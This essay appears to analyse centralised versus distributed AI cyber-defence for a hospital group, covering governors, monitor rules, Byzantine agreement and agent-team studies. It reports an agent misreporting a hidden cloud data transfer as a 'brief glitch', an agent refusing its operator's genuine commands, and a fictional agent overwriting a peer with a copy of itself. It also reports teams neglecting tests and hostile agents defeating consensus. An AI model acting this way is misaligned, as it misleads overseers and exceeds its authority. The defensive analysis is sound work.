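An attacker who controls the model can do more harm when the monitor is missing rules. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, such an attacker caused an average harm of 0.69 out of 10 when the monitor had all its rules, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%. Human review reduced the harm at every level but couldn't make up for the missing rules.

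The governor is therefore a single point of failure for automatic response, because if it stops, no order gets through. This failure is fairly mild, with the same effect as if the core stopped sending orders. Edge agents keep their last policy, and hospital staff can act by hand if they have an emergency route that doesn't depend on the governor. That route needs its own strict controls, since an attacker would otherwise use it to bypass the governor.

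A governor that wrongly approves orders is more dangerous, especially if staff have stopped checking the core because they trust it. The governor's small size makes such errors easier to find but doesn't rule them out. CrowdStrike's Content Validator was also an automatic check, and it passed the faulty file. The governor's code rarely needs to change, while detection rules may change several times a day. The hospital can test the governor thoroughly, release changes in stages and require a second administrator for every change to the protected list.

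Some of the rules can run on the devices themselves. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a hard-coded layer on each device that uses no AI and checks every action before the device carries it out. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. In the hospital, the medication server could refuse any isolation order that lacks local approval, even if an attacker controlled both the core and the central governor. The drawback is that staff would also have to approve the isolation when the server really was infected.

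A limit on the total number of isolations still needs a central governor to count them. A backup for that governor needs an up-to-date copy of the count and the times of recent actions. If the backup starts counting from zero, an attacker who can crash the governor resets the limit with each crash.

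## Does distributing the core remove the risk?

A governor limits what the core can order, but a single core still makes every proposal. Some researchers would go further and divide the core's job among many decision-makers. Their argument has three premises: the failure of a central core alone can disable the whole defence, separate decision-makers fail independently, and coordinating them adds less risk than dividing the job removes.

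SentinelOne's outage and the attack on Stryker support the claim that a central system can fail alone, at least for jobs that only a centre can do. It is much less certain that separate cores fail independently or that coordinating them is safe.

### Three proposals for a distributed defence

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) was written for a NATO research group and deals with computer networks in wartime. It starts with a vehicle or drone whose computers an enemy has infected. The enemy may also be jamming the radio, so the vehicle can't send telemetry to a distant centre or receive orders from it. An agent on board therefore has to find and fight the malware alone. The agent may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where the agent runs. When a connection is available, a person or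 a central command system can observe and redirect the agent.

The group compares two ways to organise several such agents on one vehicle. Either a master agent makes all the decisions, or the agents negotiate as equals. Negotiation removes the master as a single point of failure, and an agent that loses contact with the others can keep protecting its own part. However, it also makes communication and coordination more complex.

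This is a strong argument for agents that can act when cut off, but a weak one for removing the centre from a hospital network, where the connection usually works. The military setting also tolerates more damage. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may break a friendly computer, and weigh this against the death and destruction an enemy could cause. In a hospital, a broken medication server may be the harm that the defence should prevent.

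KAUST, a Saudi university, has a project called *Cyber Resilient Decentralized Agentic Security Operation Center (SOC)*. A security operations centre is the team and equipment that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. KAUST makes three objections to centralising it: attackers have one target whose loss disables the whole defence, sending all the data to one place is expensive, and the round trip delays the response. The last objection is weaker than it sounds because, in Microsoft's QNET example, most of the delay came from the core's analysis, which wouldn't necessarily run faster closer to the infected machine.

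The project treats decentralisation as a matter of degree. Monitoring, decisions and responses could each move closer to the devices separately, so a hospital could detect attacks locally and still decide centrally how to respond.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hephaestus*, go furthest. They propose "resilient agent legions", large populations of defensive agents that exchange methods with one another instead of only sending logs upwards. Each agent carries a package that links a type of security event to the right response, and can update it as it learns. The agents differ on purpose, which makes it harder to attack them all. But agents can also pass on harmful methods, and 10,000 agents that rewrite their own rules would be very hard to audit. Li and colleagues leave open how to govern such a population.

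None of the three proposals includes a test of a complete peer-to-peer defence. KAUST describes a feasibility project, and *Hephaestus* is a research agenda. Kott and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, agents with the abilities they wanted did not yet exist.

### What a centre does better

Suppose each of the hospital group's ten sites has its own core, which raises an alarm after 20 failed logins to one account within an hour. An attacker who tries an account 15 times at each site in that hour makes 150 attempts without setting off an alarm. A centre that adds up the attempts would detect them easily. The sites could exchange their counts, but the component that adds them up would be a small centre.

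A centre also keeps policy consistent. If nine sites block a dangerous type of file and the tenth allows it, the attacker will use the tenth.

A single core also makes mistakes easier to investigate. If it wrongly isolates twelve machines, its records show which evidence led to the order, whereas an investigator would have to reconstruct the messages between ten cores that had negotiated it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems of language-model agents, that a local error can pass from agent to agent in tightly coordinated systems until its original cause is hard to find.

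These are good reasons to collect information in one place, but weaker reasons to let a centre isolate every device, because it can correlate logins and keep records without being able to issue orders.

### Do separate cores fail separately?

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of compromising any given core, and compromises are independent. The effect of having four cores depends on how they share authority.

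| Arrangement | Cores the attacker needs | Chance in a year | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | The only one | 5% | Control of all 10,000 devices |
| Four cores, each able to command every device | Any one | 18.5% | Control of all 10,000 devices |
| Four cores with 2,500 devices each | Any one | 18.5% | Usually control of 2,500 devices |
| Four cores that must agree on each order | Any two | 1.4% | The ability to split or block the group's decisions |

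Four cores that each control every device are much worse than one, because the attacker can choose the weakest. Dividing the devices among the cores leaves the average loss unchanged. If each core has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the average loss is 500 devices a year whether one core controls 10,000 devices or four control 2,500 each. But dividing them replaces a rare disaster at every site with more frequent ones at a few sites. A hospital group should usually prefer that, since working sites can take patients from those that are down.

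Requiring agreement looks best by far. The chance that all four cores stay safe is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, and the chance that exactly one is compromised is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 17.1%. The remaining 1.4% is the chance that two or more are compromised.

This figure assumes that the cores fail independently. They may instead all fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points of risk come from a cause that compromises all four cores together, and that each core otherwise has a separate 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that two or more are compromised is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0006, or 4.1%, so running four cores would reduce the hospital's risk only from 5% to 4.1%.

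Adding cores hardly helps. With seven cores, an attacker would need to compromise three, which has a probability of 0.4% if the cores are independent but 4.0% with the shared cause. Halving the shared part of the risk from 4 percentage points to 2, while keeping each core's total risk at about 5%, would lower the probability for four cores to 2.5%. Money is therefore better spent on making the cores different than on adding copies.

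Four cores in different buildings may still fail together for several reasons. If they all use the same language model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the others. A common supplier can send them all the same faulty or malicious update. Cores that read the same telemetry receive the same false reports. If they rely on one login system, an attacker with one stolen administrator account can take control of them all.

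A small experiment shows how alike copies of a model can be. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. When each agent's prompt contained a different number, groups running the model Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average. They completed 6.00 without a number and 5.12 when all nine agents received the same one. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Haiku made the same choice in every condition. A trivial difference in input can keep copies of some models from all making the same choice. But it can't give one core knowledge that the others lack, so it would do little against a false diagnosis that fools the underlying model.

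### Byzantine agreement

Cores must exchange votes to agree, and a compromised core can send different votes to different cores. Engineers call this kind of arbitrary misbehaviour Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The paper shows that without signed messages, tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Tolerating one compromised core therefore takes at least four cores, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

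Three cores are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose core A tells core B to isolate a server, and core C tells B that A said to leave it alone. Either C is lying, or A is lying and gave B and C different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which core is lying. If B must obey A whenever A is honest, it has to isolate the server in both cases. By the same reasoning, C has to follow whatever A told it. So if A is the liar, B and C do opposite things even though both are honest.

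A fourth core, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each forward A's message to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three messages it has received. If C forwards a false message, B still has two true messages and one false one. If A sends false messages, the three honest cores all have the same three messages, so they reach the same decision.

The exchange takes many messages. In the paper's basic method, four cores need 9 messages to agree on what one of them sent, and seven cores need 156. Later methods need fewer, but a system with thousands of edge agents still wouldn't have all of them vote.

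Signatures make agreement easier because C can no longer invent an order from A. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and discover that A is faulty. Three cores can then agree even if one is compromised. For a majority vote to be right as well as unanimous, honest cores must still outnumber compromised ones, so tolerating f compromised cores requires 2f + 1 cores in total. With three cores and an independent 5% risk for each, the chance that two or more are compromised is 0.7%. This is half the figure for four cores, because the attacker has fewer cores to attack.

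The result for signed messages assumes a core can tell when an expected message is missing, usually by setting a time limit. If nobody knows in advance how late a message may be, agreement takes 3f + 1 participants even with signatures. An attacker who can slow the hospital's network may therefore weaken a scheme that relies on three cores.

Agreement also doesn't make the evidence true. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that all processors use the same input, which may still be meaningless if the sensor is faulty. Four honest cores can therefore agree to isolate the twelve neighbours that a captured ward computer falsely accuses. Adding voters doesn't replace an independent check, such as the network switch's records.

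### Language models as voters

Majority voting assumes that honest processors produce the same output from the same input. Processors that follow fixed rules do this, but language models may not. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason classical guarantees don't apply to agents built on language models. It adds that the guarantees assume a fixed number of compromised participants, whereas an infection can spread from agent to agent.

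That conclusion is too strong, because ordinary code can handle the exchange of votes even if a language model decides how to vote. The main problem is that disagreement among honest cores uses up the dissenting votes that the system can tolerate from compromised ones. Suppose an isolation needs three of four votes, and each honest core independently recognises a real attack 90% of the time. With four honest cores, the vote passes 95% of the time, which is better than one core alone. If an attacker controls one core and always votes no, the other three must all recognise the attack, which happens only 73% of the time. The attacker can't order any action, but can leave more than a quarter of real attacks on the hospital uncontained.

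Letting models talk until they agree works much worse than counting votes in code. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents running two Qwen3 models had to agree on a number, and it didn't matter which number. A single hostile agent made agreement collapse. Even without one, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often. Agreement is difficult partly because an agent can't tell an honest message from a hostile one by reading it, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes.

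*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a simple filter could help agents agree when some of the group are hostile. Fifteen honest agents, all running a small Llama model, tried to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. At the study's standard setting and without the filter, they agreed in seven of ten trials with no hostile agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. In theory, a suitable method could tolerate seven hostile agents. The filter, written in ordinary code, removed the most extreme proposals before each agent saw the rest. With two hostile agents, for example, it removed the two highest and two lowest. Agreement rose to 100%. The filter also worked when it was set for six hostile agents and there were fewer.

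The hostile agents in this test proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. An attacker who proposed plausible values could evade it. The method could still be useful for the severity score that a governor relies on. If four cores report 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, dropping the highest and lowest leaves two scores of 0.3, so one compromised core can't create an emergency by itself.

In some agreement schemes, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) explains that several malicious leaders in a row can make such a scheme fail repeatedly, and that each new round needs more slow calls to a language model. In the paper's alternative, some agents write answers at the same time and others score them independently. The paper reports that this method tolerates malicious agents and selects better answers. Avoiding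 repeated rounds would matter for a defence that has to contain an attack within minutes.

### Teams compared with a single agent

Coordination can also go wrong when every agent is honest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the result showed which one the agents favoured.

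With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Tests of one agent are therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

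The gap in the sepsis task seems to have arisen mainly because nobody felt responsible for the whole system. Team members tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. They explained far less in the news task, and the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

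Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead helped because it could see the whole system and had the power to act on what it saw. A defensive core has the same view and power, which also make it worth attacking.

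*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users but shared a limited resource. One setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook the patients they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, with Claude Opus 5, separate agents succeeded in 70.2% of cases and a single coordinator in 84.6%. With GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 56.9% and 92.6%.

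In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 agents missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. More explicit instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Much of the advantage of a centre can therefore come from clear rules, which separate agents can also follow.

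The remedy that worked depended on the setting. When agents shared a computing budget, a lead that ranked jobs by value let groups of four and eight agents outperform a single coordinator, but not the largest groups. When personal assistants placed group orders, letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference. A platform rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. On reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 honoured the user's request 73.1% of the time with this rule and 45.5% without it.

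These settings differ from cyber defence in several ways.

| Feature | Software teams | Agents serving different users | Cores at the hospital's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Shared | Different for each user | Shared |
| Attacker | None | None | May control telemetry or a core |
| Relevant facts | In a workspace that all agents can read | Often split among agents | Split among sites |
| Task | Build software | Divide money, time or appointments | Contain attacks within minutes |

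The hospital's cores share a goal, so they should have fewer conflicts than assistants with different users. They also face an attacker who can exploit each gap, which neither study tested. The most relevant finding is that an agent can receive a warning and not act on it. If an attack crosses from one site to another, each site's core may leave the response to the other. The studies are good evidence that distributed agents need clear responsibilities, but much weaker evidence that one central core is safer against an attacker.

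### A test bed of home agents

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a distributed system that people used every day. Three language-model agents ran on a small desktop computer, an Android phone and a mini-PC, and controlled lights, switches, sensors and a camera. They communicated through MQTT, a simple messaging system common in home devices. All messages passed through one program, the broker, so the system still had a central component.

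The researchers sent the broker messages with no sender, messages with a false sender, copies of old commands, and commands that bypassed the agents' usual checks. The broker accepted all of them. Genuine commands took effect and received confirmation in about 117 milliseconds on average, so a forged order to unlock a door could succeed before anyone noticed.

Other problems arose without a break-in. The agents copied task descriptions into their messages instead of referring to one shared file, and within minutes their copies no longer matched. After the researchers sent forged messages, the main agent distrusted everything on that channel and refused genuine commands from its operator. A person had to restore trust through Telegram, a separate messaging service. An attacker could cause the same lockout just by sending obvious forgeries.

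In another test, the researchers cut the phone's Wi-Fi and made it switch to a USB connection. The phone was out of contact for 35.7 seconds, and network recovery took 33.6 of them. Reconnecting to the broker took about 9 milliseconds. The test covered a single switch of an unusual kind, and Zhan and colleagues expect a switch to a mobile network to be faster.

Software that runs a model locally can also send data to the cloud. When the researchers sent the phone more sensor data than its local model could handle, the software passed the data to a cloud provider without telling the user, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". A hospital that chose local cores to avoid depending on an outside model could start depending on one under heavy load, perhaps during an attack.

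Only some of these failures come from distributing the decisions.

| Failure | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Forged and replayed commands | Missing authentication | Signatures, single-use numbers and rules on who may send what |
| Copies that no longer match | Distribution | A shared record with version numbers |
| The operator's lockout | Missing authentication, and a model that judged the channel by its content | Code that discards invalid messages before the model reads them |
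| 35.7 seconds without contact | Recovery of the network connection | A second connection that is already running |
| Data sent to the cloud | A hidden fallback setting | Blocking the fallback, or recording and reporting it |

A central core with unsigned orders would accept forgeries just as readily, so the first failure isn't an argument against distribution. Distribution does give staff more keys and permissions to manage, and the mismatched copies are a real drawback of dividing the work. Zhan and colleagues reduced that problem with a shared record that tracked every change, but they didn't build or test signatures or the other security measures.

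### Central advice with local limits

A mixed design is meant to keep the centre's broad view while limiting its authority. The centre correlates telemetry from all sites and advises them. Each site has a small core that can take urgent, reversible actions, and a governor whose limits the centre can't change.

| Action in the hospital group | Who decides | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|
| Block known malware on one machine | The edge agent | Supplies rules in stages |
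| Isolate an office computer for 30 minutes | The site's core, up to an hourly limit | Advises and keeps a record |
| Block a file at all ten sites | Each site's core | Proposes the block, one group of sites at a time |
| Isolate the medication server | A person at the site | Advises |
| Wipe a device | Two people | None |

If each site allows 20 automatic isolations an hour, an attacker who controls the centre can cause at most 200 in the first hour instead of 10,000, and one who controls a single site's core can cause at most 20. Ransomware could infect machines faster than this limit allows them to be isolated, so a local administrator needs a quick but well-protected way to raise it.

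The design handles a loss of contact with the centre better than other failures. Each site keeps its last policy and can still isolate an infected office computer, though it no longer receives warnings from other sites. This preserves the most convincing part of NATO's argument without requiring agents to negotiate every decision.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* gives a fictional military example of the handover. An agent finds suspected malware and asks the command centre for advice. When it gets no reply, it asks two neighbouring agents. They don't reply either, so it acts alone. Because it isn't certain of its verdict, it starts by confining the malware to a decoy, which is a sensible first step because it is cautious and local.

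The next step in the story is more dangerous. The agent receives a late reply from one neighbour with an invalid signature, concludes that an attacker has compromised the neighbour, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself. But an invalid signature shows only that the message isn't authentic. An outsider could have sent it in the neighbour's name to get a healthy agent removed. The hospital's agents should discard such messages and alert staff, and no agent should have authority to replace another. The article suggests requiring several agents to approve before one copies itself to a new device.

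Bad central advice can still affect every site at once. If false telemetry convinces the centre that a harmless program is malware, ten sites that automatically follow its advice provide no more protection against the error than one. Requiring each site to find its own evidence would prevent this, but it would also delay the response to a worm that had already hit another site. A compromise is to let a central warning reduce the local evidence required. For an hour after a warning, a site that normally needs two independent signs of infection before it isolates a computer could act on one.

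The sites also need rules for disagreements with the centre. After a connection outage, the centre may list a computer as healthy although the site has isolated it. An office computer could stay isolated until the isolation expires or someone checks the machine, but the medication server should stay connected while staff investigate. Both sides should work from one versioned record, so that an old central list doesn't silently overwrite a newer local decision.

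Somebody must be responsible for handling attacks that cross from one site to another. The results for software teams suggest giving this job to one person or agent and writing down what a safe outcome is. The role needs access to all ten sites' records and the power to pause automatic isolations, but not the power to order new ones. An attacker who took over the role could still stop the sites from containing an infection, so each pause should expire after a few minutes unless a second person renews it.

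No study has tested this combination as a whole, but the hospital can test much of it with an exercise. Staff could disconnect the centre for an hour, send one site a forged warning, and start a harmless simulated infection that spreads between two others. They would learn whether each site keeps working, whether the site that receives the forged warning rejects it, and whether anyone takes charge of the infection.
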